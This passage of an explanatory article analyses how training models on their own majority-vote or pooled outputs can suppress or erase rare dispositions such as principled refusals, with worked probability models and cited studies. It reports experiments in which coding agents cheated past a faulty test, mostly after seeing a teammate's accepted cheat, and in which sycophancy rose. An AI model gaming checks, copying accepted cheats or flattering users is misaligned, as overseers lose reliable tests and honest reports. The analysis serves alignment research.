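# How training AI models on consensus outputs can remove minority dispositions

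## Consensus training and minority dispositions

Consensus training is a family of methods that train a language model on its own outputs, using agreement among them as the training signal. A developer samples many answers to the same question, treats the most common one as correct, and adjusts the model to give that answer more often. These methods avoid the expense of having people write or check answers, and they have raised scores on mathematics tests. They also tend to make any behavior that appears in only a minority of the samples rarer. Such behavior is usually a mistake, but it may sometimes be a response that a person would have wanted to keep.

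Suppose ten AI agents (language models that act through software tools) receive the same doubtful instruction to change the dates on some safety inspections so that the records match the schedule. Nine comply, and one declines, writing that the change would mislead anyone who relies on the records. The developer collects the ten transcripts, keeps only what most of the agents did, and trains a successor model on that. The successor never trains on the refusal, even though nobody decided that it should refuse less.

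An experiment has come close to this scenario. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past a test, and told agents that could not finish the task as specified to write ABORT and explain why. Some agents could also see a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. Of the agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna that saw one, 94% cheated too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If one Opus agent joined a team with nine luna agents and a model were trained on what the majority did, the training data would consist mostly of cheats. Vaid trained no models, though, and leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set does lasting harm.

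### A disposition has a rate

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that end in it, and the majority answer as the one with the largest sum. Since nobody can add up all the chains, the paper estimates these sums by sampling some chains and counting how often each answer appears. A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way on a certain kind of prompt. It can be measured the same way, as the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour, so saying that a model refuses a kind of request is shorthand for the percentage of responses in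 which it refuses.

Models often refuse the same request well under 100% of the time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of modest size, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). An AI judge classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals in 20 tries and another drew 10. Some of this variation is noise in the judging, and because the 20 tries mix four temperatures, "2 in 20" is not the refusal rate at any one temperature. Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between topics. Verdicts on requests about self-harm hardly varied, while 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer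 than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed. Inconsistent refusals seem to be most common when it is unclear whether the request does any harm.

A minority disposition is one that shows in fewer than half of a model's samples, or in fewer than half of the agents in a population. Training affects these two cases differently, even when the counts are the same. For example, one refusal in ten could come from ten runs of a single model that refuses a tenth of the time, in which case every copy carries the disposition weakly. It could also come from ten different agents, one of which always refuses the request while the other nine never do. Training the single model towards compliance weakens a tendency it already has, whereas a successor to the ten agents gets the dissenter's disposition only if the training data includes the dissenter's transcripts (or if the developer happens to start from the dissenter's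 weights).

How reliably a model refuses is also some evidence of whether the refusal is principled, meaning that it rests on a reason the model would apply to similar cases. An agent that declines every request to falsify a record, however worded, looks principled. A refusal in one sample out of twenty may be an accident of sampling, or it could rest on a principled reason that the model rarely reaches. Finding out requires tests on similar cases, because counting refusals on one prompt doesn't show whether the model would apply the same reason elsewhere.

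Copies of one model can also disagree because they have different jobs. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three specialist agents, all running on the model GLM-4.6V, that looked at the same scan. The radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. Another agent, which combined the three opinions, noted that imaging expertise was relevant but sided with the two agents that had called the ventricles normal.

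### From agreement to training

The voting step was developed before the training step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed prompting a model to reason step by step, sampling many chains of reasoning, and returning the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Sampling 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) still calls this the simplest and most widely used method of its kind.

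Voting alone does not change the model, so minority answers that lose the vote are just as likely to appear on the next run. That changes once the winning answers become training data. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter model on the solutions that had won the vote, without using an answer key. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% with voting alone to 82.1% after fine-tuning. Training a model on its own outputs is called self-training. It becomes consensus training when agreement among samples or agents determines what the model learns. The winning answer is called a pseudo-label because the training procedure treats it as correct on the grounds that it was the most common among the model's own samples.

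Methods differ in how they treat answers that lose the vote. Huang and colleagues left them out of training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for an answer that matches the majority and zero for any other, and the next round of votes comes from the updated model. Test-time reinforcement learning applies this rule to the questions on which the model is being tested. Samanta and colleagues have copies of a model debate before the vote. In the variants that mostly worked best, they then train the model to prefer responses that side with the consensus over dissenting ones, so the dissenting responses serve as examples of what not to write.

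Training on consensus outputs requires a way to count matching answers. Wang and colleagues pointed out that their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A refusal is free text, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same before taking a vote. If the rule treats differently worded refusals as different answers, it will split the vote for refusing.

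Developers can also train on a population without taking a vote on each question. They gather what many agents have written, such as transcripts, code and reports, and train a successor on the pool. If one agent in ten refuses and the developer leaves the pool alone, that agent contributes a tenth of the examples, and a successor that copied the pool faithfully would refuse about a tenth of the time. A filter that keeps the typical transcripts works much like a vote, and training on pooled output counts as consensus training when the developer selects examples by agreement in this way. Sampling at low temperature makes rare responses rarer even before filtering, and a small pool can miss a rare behaviour by chance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how common patterns become overrepresented and rare ones gradually diminish when developers repeatedly train successors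 on model output.

Developers accept these side effects because human labels are scarce. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that a program can check a mathematical answer against a key, but each new problem still needs a key. Experts are expensive, and many open-ended tasks have no single right answer. Consensus training uses agreement among samples instead of a key. This agreement provides no independent evidence of correctness, and they warn that it can reinforce mistakes that a model's outputs share.

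It is less clear how common the practice is in commercial models. Researchers at Google and Meta have published consensus methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies a wider family of methods that train a model to agree with itself, and finds relatives of these in the training of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. The relatives it names for those models are rejection sampling and best-of-N selection, which generate several responses and keep those that pass a check or score highest, without a majority vote. Training on selected model output therefore seems routine, but the evidence for majority voting in particular comes mostly from research papers.

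### Mode collapse and model collapse

Two established terms describe a loss of variety in what models produce, and it does not help that they differ by one letter.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical responses, often after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured it by having models write stories that begin "Once upon a time" while an AI judge labelled features such as each story's genre, location and main character. Larger raw models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, the larger models generally wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones. One round of training is enough to cause mode collapse. The explanation that Springer and colleagues give requires only that the training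 data be narrower than what the model learned from before, whether or not a model wrote it.

Model collapse is the progressive loss of a data distribution's rare parts, and then of its shape, when developers train successive generations of models on earlier models' outputs. The loss is measured against the original data. Researchers use the term loosely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, one of which is sometimes also called mode collapse. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic set-ups, particularly discarding all earlier data at each generation, but they take the threat to rare cases seriously. The loss of rare cases is the version of model collapse that matters for a behaviour that appears in one response out of ten or a hundred. Average scores can hide this loss, because a model may do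 as well as before on typical inputs after it has lost the unusual ones.

### Suppression and erasure

A behaviour that seems to have disappeared may be suppressed or erased. A suppressed behaviour is rare in ordinary use, but prompting or light training can still bring it out. An erased behaviour no longer appears in ordinary use, and nobody can bring it back without new outside data. A developer who notices a suppressed refusal can repair it with little effort. After erasure, someone has to know what was lost and supply the missing examples again.

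Research on unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model, draws a similar distinction. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) separates behavioural suppression, in which the outputs stop under normal prompting but the knowledge may persist in the model's parameters, from true forgetting, in which the model behaves like one that never saw the data. It classes most current gradient-based methods as suppression and calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge. If deliberate attempts to delete knowledge mostly just hide it, then consensus training, which affects minority dispositions by accident, may well only hide them too. This argument from analogy is limited because unlearning is usually one short intervention, whereas consensus training can go on for many rounds.

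*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers a model that reports which attributes an input has and has been trained to stop reporting one of them. The paper counts that attribute's detector as recovered only if it distinguishes inputs that have the attribute from inputs that lack it. Increasing the suppressed output is not enough. The same condition should apply to refusals. The tenth agent's disposition was to decline the falsified dates and continue with honest paperwork, so a prompt that makes the successor refuse everything has not recovered it.

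### The claim and its three links

The worry about consensus training amounts to a chain of three claims:

1. Consensus training lowers the rate of minority behaviours.
2. Repeating the training drives that rate towards zero.
3. Principled refusals are among the behaviours that disappear.

The first claim is close to true by construction on the training prompts, since the procedure rewards only the majority response. How far the effect spreads to other prompts needs testing. A model trained on its own majority answers to algebra problems might refuse doubtful instructions just as often as before.

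The second claim has a plausible mechanism. Each round of training changes the samples that vote in the next round, so a small lead can grow. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls the outcome "selection-induced diversity collapse" and reports that alternative correct solutions become harder to sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one run in which the share of samples giving the most common answer rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. The run used a small model on competition problems where its majority answers were nearly always wrong. It doesn't show whether the rate of a minority behaviour keeps falling or settles at some floor when the majority is right more often.

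The third claim is the least secure because it holds only if refusals start out in the minority. They usually don't when requests are plainly harmful. Larsen's four models refused such requests between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that training on majority votes strengthens whichever of refusal and compliance already dominates, so refusals can become more or less common. The refusals at risk are those that go against what most samples or agents would do, as with the inspection dates.

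The process that would remove such a refusal would also remove rare errors and rare misconduct, and most minority positions are not principled objections. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates among three agents and found a two-to-one split in 39.1% of cases, with the dissenting agent right in about a quarter of those. Africa and Mani trained models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied methods that reward self-agreement. Reward hacking (gaming the check instead of doing the task) generally declined, while sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) increased.

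Vaid's coding agents illustrate how consensus training could select against either cheating or honesty, depending on which is less common. Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time, so training on the majority of those runs should make cheating rarer. When the same model could see a cheat that had been accepted, only 6% of agents were honest, and the same training would select against them.

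## Mathematical models of voting on a rare behaviour

A short calculation shows how fast a majority vote would remove a rare behaviour if nothing else affected the training. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request with probability p and complies otherwise. For each of many such requests, a developer draws n independent samples (an odd number, to avoid ties), checks whether refusal or compliance got more votes, and keeps one response from the winning side. The developer then trains a successor, which copies this training data exactly. Its refusal rate is therefore the chance that refusal wins a vote:

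f(p) = the sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n votes are refusals, so f(p) is the upper half of a binomial distribution. With five votes, refusal wins if it gets three, four or five of them:

f(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This function is the majority map. Applying it n times gives the rate after n rounds of training.

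| Starting rate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 16.3% | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| 49% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 96.7% | 99.96% |

The map leaves only three rates unchanged: 0, 1/2 and 1. The rate of 1/2 is unstable, because each round of five-vote training multiplies small distances from it by about 1.9. A behaviour at 49% therefore declines slowly at first and then faster, reaching 28% after five rounds and 2% after seven. Rates near 0 or 1 converge to them very quickly. The map is symmetrical about 1/2, so 30% falls to 16.3% in one round and 70% rises to 83.7%. If the behaviour at 30% is an arithmetic error, three rounds of voting almost eliminate it.

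Adding votes speeds up the loss. A behaviour at 30% falls in one round to 21.6% with three votes, 16.3% with five, 7.8% with eleven and 2.6% with twenty-one. The behaviour's share of a large sample is usually close to its true rate, so a minority behaviour seldom wins by chance. The effect is much stronger for very rare behaviours, which must appear at least three times to win a five-vote panel and at least eleven times to win a panel of twenty-one. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) similarly notes that correct answers a model seldom finds have an exponentially small chance of winning a majority.

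### Why the average rate is not enough

An audit might find that a model refuses 10% of doubtful instructions. That figure does not determine what five-vote training will do.

If the model refuses each such instruction with probability 10%, the map applies directly, and the refusal rate falls to 0.86% in one round. But the model might instead always refuse a tenth of the instructions and never refuse the rest. Every vote is then unanimous, so the refusal rate stays at 10% however many rounds the developer runs.

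The 10% could also come from a population of ten agents, one of which always refuses. A panel of five different agents includes the refuser half the time, and it loses four to one whenever it is there. The successor never refuses. (If the developer drew agents with replacement, the refuser could fill three seats by luck, and the answer would be 0.86% again.)

The average refusal rate can even rise. A model that refuses a sixth of the instructions 60% of the time, and never refuses the others, also has an average rate of 10%. After one round the average is 11.4%, and over further rounds it approaches 16.7%, because refusal is the majority response to every instruction that the model ever refuses. In general, the map should be applied to each prompt separately before the results are averaged.

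Real models vary a great deal between prompts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* sampled 32 answers from a small Qwen mathematics model to each of 83 competition problems. On some problems nearly all the samples agreed, and on others the answers were scattered. Refusals vary in the same way. The two copyright requests from Larsen's study drew 2 and 10 refusals in 20 tries each. If those proportions were the true rates, one round of voting with a five-vote panel would almost eliminate refusals of the first request and leave refusals of the second at 50%.

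A model that refuses on principle, applying the same reason consistently, will tend to refuse certain prompts nearly every time, so those refusals usually survive a vote among its own outputs. That consistency doesn't protect them in a vote across a population of agents, where the model has only one vote.

### Refusals that split their own vote

So far there have been only two possible responses. Free text allows many more, and the most common response then wins, possibly with far less than half of the votes.

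A model might refuse 60% of the time, using four wordings equally often (15% each), and comply the other 40% of the time, always with the same altered spreadsheet. If the counting rule treats each wording as a separate answer, compliance will almost always win with many samples, even though most of them are refusals. In a panel of five samples with ties broken at random, compliance wins 55% of the time. If the rule counted all refusals together, compliance would win only 32% of the time.

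The number of votes an answer needs to win therefore depends on how its rivals split the remaining votes. *Compute Aligned Training* describes this as a moving threshold set by the strongest rival answer. The threshold can be as low as 10% early in training.

Vote splitting can also favour refusals. When the task is to write an essay, every compliant response will be different, while a stock refusal may be worded identically each time. Under exact matching, a refusal in 20% of samples could then beat compliance in 80%. Refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request are more likely to vary in wording, so exact matching probably puts them at a disadvantage compared with stock refusals.

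The obvious fix is to group responses by meaning before counting them. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list one such method, which clusters responses by meaning and rewards each one in proportion to the size of its cluster. They also point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting votes. Someone still has to decide whether a response that changes half of the dates but objects to changing the rest belongs with the refusals.

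### Voters that influence each other

The majority map assumes that the votes are independent. A simple way to relax this is to let all voters copy a single sample with probability c and vote independently the rest of the time. Refusal then wins with probability

c · p + (1 − c) · f(p)

With c at one half and p at 10%, the successor refuses 5.4% of the time, compared with 0.86% when the five voters are independent. Five voters who always copy each other act as a single voter, so the minority behaviour wins the vote exactly as often as it occurs. This kind of correlation therefore slows the loss of rare behaviours, but it reduces the vote's ability to remove rare mistakes by the same amount.

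Debate makes agents' answers dependent in a different way, because agents may change them after reading the others'. Samanta and colleagues found that three trained copies of a small Qwen model agreed unanimously on 27.2% of grade-school problems before reading each other's answers and on 43.4% afterwards. When a dissenter switches sides, its final transcript supports the majority, so a developer who trains on final transcripts may have no record of the dissent, even as an example to avoid.

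Shared context can matter more than either effect, because it may change how often every agent misbehaves. Vaid's coding agents cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. If the agents voted in panels of five and were otherwise independent, cheating would win a majority in 0.3% of panels in the first condition and 99.8% in the second, where all five votes would depend heavily on the same transcript.

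### Three ways to use the vote

The majority map shows which side wins a vote, but not how strongly training then acts on the losing side. Samanta and colleagues compare the main methods on the same debates. Here, π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a response y, y⁺ is a response on the winning side, and y⁻ is a dissenting one.

**Drop the dissent.** The developer trains only on the winning side, as Huang and colleagues did, by minimising

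−log π(y⁺)

averaged over the winning responses. The refusal does not appear in this formula. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so raising some must lower others.

**Reward agreement.** Under the one-or-zero reward for matching the majority, written r(y), the training step weights each response by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

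A(y) = r(y) − (average reward in the group)

When four of five samples comply, each compliant response gets a weight of +0.2 and the refusal gets −0.8. Training now directly discourages the refusal, whose weight is four times as large in magnitude as that of any single compliant response.

A common variant divides these weights by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns them into +0.5 and −2. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that, under this variant, each winning response gets a larger weight when fewer samples agree. An answer that wins with 4 votes out of 16 gets three times the weight per sample of an answer that wins with 12. A compliant response that won only because the refusals split their vote would therefore get an especially large weight.

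**Train against dissent.** One form of the preference training used by Samanta and colleagues, direct preference optimisation, takes pairs of a winning and a dissenting response and minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π₀ is a reference model, usually the model before the update, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model has to move away from π₀ to satisfy the formula. Only the gap between the two responses matters, so the model can reduce the loss by making the refusal less likely even if compliance gets no likelier.

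This last method has the objective that pushes hardest against the minority. Under its formula, a preference counts as 90% learned only when the odds of the winning response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of 9 to the power 1/β. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* sets the corresponding parameter to 0.1, which makes the factor about 3.5 billion. Training normally stops long before that, but the loss keeps pushing the odds in that direction. Imitation has no comparable target for the dissenting response.

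Samanta and colleagues' results fit this ranking, though they measured accuracy rather than the rate of minority answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 22.9% of a set of competition problems correctly before training. Imitation raised its accuracy to 23.2%, rewarding agreement to 29.7%, and preference pairs to 46.0%. But the Phi-4B model did better with rewards than with preference pairs on two of the three problem sets.

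Both of the stronger methods need at least one dissenting sample. If all five samples comply, every reward equals the average, no pair can be formed, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in 59% of five-sample groups when the refusal rate is 10%, and in 95% when it is 1%. Both methods therefore push strongly against refusal while it is fairly common, but do so less and less often as it becomes rare.

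### The convergence proof

The majority map assumes a fresh successor that copies the winners perfectly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers the more realistic case in which one model is trained in small steps under a majority reward, and proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up earning full reward for it. The paper mentions the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem, which would also earn full reward.

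The proof has four steps:

1. The training step is a sum over all possible answers, with each answer's contribution multiplied by its reward.
2. Only the majority answer has a reward of 1, so every other term is zero.
3. What remains raises the log-probability of the majority answer by roughly η · π(y\*) · ‖∇log π(y\*)‖², where y\* is that answer, η is the learning rate, and the last factor is the squared length of the gradient. This quantity is never negative.
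4. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the rising sequence must converge, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it converges to 0, which means a probability of 1.

The last step needs more justification, because a sequence that rises towards a ceiling can level off below it. The conclusion still holds in their setting, because they treat the model as a table with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. There, the quantity in step 3 shrinks to zero only when the probability reaches 1, so the sequence can't level off below 1.

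The table is a large simplification, because a real network uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. The proof also assumes that the winner of the sampled vote is always the model's most likely answer, and it leaves out the penalty that developers often add to keep the model close to its starting point.

The proposition is in one way more threatening to minorities than the majority map, because the winner does not need more than half of the probability. Refusals split across several wordings could lose even with a combined share of 60%. It is less threatening in that it does not specify how fast losing outputs disappear, so a refusal that will eventually vanish may still be there when training stops.

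### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

The sampled winner may not be the most likely answer when a panel is small or a vote is close. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* analyses how this affects the quality of the training signal for questions with two possible answers, where the model gives the correct one with probability ρ. It distinguishes two ways the vote can be wrong.

One is a wrong underlying majority. If ρ is below 1/2, the model favours the wrong answer, and a vote over infinitely many samples would return it. The other is sampling noise, in which the panel happens to disagree with the model's own preference. The chance V of such an upset with m samples obeys

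V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

The vote is wrong with probability V when the underlying majority is right, and with probability 1 − V when the majority is wrong. More samples shrink V, which makes the vote more likely to be right in the first case and more likely to be wrong in the second. If the majority is wrong and ρ is 30%, the bound implies that the correct answer wins at most 7.7% of votes with 32 samples and at most 0.6% with 64.

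In an experiment with 16, 32 and 64 samples per problem, larger panels gave steadier labels and steadier gains in accuracy, as this analysis predicts.

The same result is less reassuring when the minority response is correct. Suppose a model rightly declines to falsify the inspection dates 30% of the time. The refusal can win the vote only through sampling noise, which a careful developer will try to reduce. According to the paper, telling a confident wrong majority from a confident right one requires outside supervision. Its own training method addresses only the noise, by making more cautious updates where the vote is close.

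With that method, the developer also stores a model's samples on a prompt once they all agree. If a later vote on the same prompt comes out differently, training pulls the model back towards the stored answer. In one test this raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. If a refusal had dropped out of the samples before they were stored, training would pull the model away from refusing even if a later majority of samples refused.

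The analysis holds the model fixed during voting, so it describes a single update rather than a long run of updates. It also assumes independent samples and exactly two possible answers.

### Small steps, penalties and other prompts

Real training rarely moves a model all the way to the winning answers in one round. If a successor moves only a tenth of the way from the old refusal rate to the rate that the majority map predicts, a 10% refusal rate falls to 9.1% in the first round instead of 0.86%. The three balance points don't change, so small steps alone slow the loss without changing the final refusal rate.

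A penalty for moving away from a reference model can change where training ends. He and colleagues show that with such a penalty, whose strength they also call β, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so a refusal that starts with a probability of 10% falls to 3.9% after one full update, 1.5% after two and 0.55% after three. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and one full update reduces the refusal's probability to almost zero. Each training step goes only part of the way to a full update. He and colleagues prove that repeating the process still concentrates all the probability on the initial majority answer, provided that this answer keeps winning the vote and every step makes it more likely.

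Their proof updates the reference model after each round, so each round's penalty is measured from the model the previous round produced. If the reference stayed at the original model, the factor of 2.7 would apply only once, and the refusal would never fall below 3.9% however long training continued. Developers do not always provide this useful floor. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* resets its reference model at every step, and some researchers train with no penalty at all.

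A small experiment by He and colleagues shows the sharpening on individual prompts. They trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. In 22 cases the model became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. They also trained it on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong and tested it on two others it had not trained on. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right, which no mathematical model that treats each prompt separately can explain.

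The most serious challenge to mathematical models that treat each prompt separately comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). Developers update an AI model on a batch of prompts at once, and all the prompts share the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, Wilson and colleagues found that less than 1% of the change in a prompt's output came from that prompt's own vote. They also examined 76 training problems on which the majority answer was wrong. On 82% of these, the update from the whole batch still pushed the model towards the correct answer, because the effect of the other prompts outweighed that of the wrong label.

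Bad votes cancel out unless they push the parameters in a common direction. Independent errors add up like a random walk, so their total grows with the square root of the number of prompts, while a shared signal grows in proportion to that number and soon dominates. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring how well the resulting update agreed with the update from the correct labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the agreement at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and at 30% the update pointed slightly the wrong way. The errors of ordinary majority votes behaved like the random flips.

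For mathematics, the majority map understates the chances of a correct answer that loses the vote on its own prompt, because training on other prompts may help it win the majority later. After 20 training steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong. The recovery was only partial, since the model trained on votes reached a majority-vote accuracy of 77.2% on the full test set, compared with 84.5% for the model trained on correct labels. The training runs were also short and used a single model, and over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, the voting errors built up slightly faster than a random walk would.

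Refusals may not benefit from this cancellation. Mistakes in algebra differ from one problem to the next, but declining to change an inspection date is much like declining to change an invoice. If refusal loses the vote on many doubtful instructions in the same batch, each loss plausibly pushes the shared parameters in a similar direction, as the length rule did. Refusal would then become less likely even on instructions where it had been the majority response, which the majority map would have counted as safe. Wilson and colleagues measured only mathematics, so this remains a conjecture. It also applies only to batches that contain doubtful instructions. In a batch of only algebra, no vote involves refusal, and any change in refusal would be a side effect that none of these models describes.

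## Mathematical models of repeated training on model output

A rare behaviour can disappear without any vote. Suppose a developer samples N transcripts from a model, keeps all of them, and trains a successor on nothing else. If the model shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance that none of the transcripts contains it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a model shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its transcripts, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no example of it. A successor that exactly copies a sample with no examples will never show the behaviour, and neither will any later model trained on that successor's output. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) applies the same calculation to words that drop out of a body of text when models keep rewriting it.

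### Genetic drift

Behaviours that appear in the sample seldom appear at exactly their original rate. A model that refuses 10% of the time will produce about 100 refusals in 1,000 transcripts, but 90 or 110 would not be unusual. A successor trained on those transcripts learns the sample's rate, and its own output varies around that new rate.

Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Their standard description of it, the Wright-Fisher model, treats each generation as a random sample of the previous one, drawn with replacement. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares words to gene variants, and a language model retrained on its own text to a population that replaces itself. If K of the N transcripts show the behaviour, the next rate is K/N, where K follows a binomial distribution with mean Np. The next rate therefore still has mean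 p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N.

This process doesn't favour compliance over refusal, whereas the majority map pushes every rate below one half downwards. The refusal will still probably die out. Its rate changes at random until it reaches 0 or 1, and then stays there. Since the expected rate stays at its starting value, p, the rate must end at 1 with probability p and at 0 with probability 1 − p. If a hundred developers each started with a model that refused 10% of the time and retrained for long enough, about ninety would end up with a model that never refuses and about ten with a model that always does.

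*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that, for almost any kind of data, a model repeatedly trained on model output with no outside data ends up producing a single output forever, and which output that is depends on chance.

### The original collapse results

Most of the debate about model collapse goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish three sources of error: finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. Their first argument assumes discrete outputs and a model that copies frequencies perfectly, so that only the error from finite samples remains, and shows that this error is enough to cause collapse. Rare outputs tend to disappear first, and an output that starts with probability q eventually disappears with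 probability 1 − q.

Shumailov and colleagues' second argument covers quantities that vary continuously, such as the length of the explanation that accompanies a refusal. The model fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to its data, draws a new sample of the same size from the curve, and fits another Gaussian to that sample. They prove that, as this repeats, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. The growing distance has less to do with rare behaviours than the shrinking variance does. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it comes from the average drifting away from its starting point, not from the vanishing tails.

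Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia text. They had the model continue every 64-token block to make an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when they kept no original data, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it at each generation. The model had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so later generations retained much of what the first had learned. They also produced some strange text, such as the ninth generation's list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours, which followed a passage about medieval church towers.

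This experiment is weaker evidence for drift than it might appear. The models generated text by beam search, which favours highly probable continuations, so rare phrasings were at a disadvantage even without the effect of chance. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, and nobody measured whether any particular rare behaviour survived. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose, fell slightly and then levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's.

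### How long the loss takes

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly a model that copies frequencies would lose a symbol. If the symbol occurs c times in the original data, it survives k rounds with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−c/k)

The time to lose a symbol is therefore roughly proportional to the number of times it first occurred. Their sharper formula replaces 1/k with a number gₖ, where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − exp(−g) of the one before. For a rare behaviour in a large dataset, this gives the following chances of loss:

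| Occurrences in the original data | Lost after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues also ran the training loop on simple models that predict each word from the few before it. They started from a Wikipedia text, generated a million tokens per round, and found that the share of surviving symbols stayed close to their bounds.

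By this estimate, drift is a poor explanation for the loss of a refusal that appears in 10% of transcripts. With a million transcripts, one round of training typically shifts that rate by about 0.03 percentage points, and no developer retrains for thousands of generations. Drift matters for behaviours with only a handful of copies in the training data. The tenth agent's objection to the false inspection dates might well be such a behaviour if few of the transcripts concern inspection records.

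Developers could in principle keep drift from removing all diversity by making each dataset larger than the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that, without real data, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. The Wright-Fisher model shows why, since a sample of size N removes, on average, a fraction 1/N of the diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ). If the sizes are N, 2N, 3N and so on, these fractions add up without limit, though very slowly. If the sizes grow faster, for instance with the square of the round number, the sum stays finite.

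Real networks do not copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro (2026) compared several small networks with the Wright-Fisher prediction in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. Two sequence generators collapsed more slowly than predicted because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than predicted, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

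### Curation against a behaviour

Developers seldom keep everything a model writes. Suppose a curation step keeps refusals half as often as other outputs, perhaps because reviewers take many of them for failed tasks. The odds of refusal then halve at each generation:

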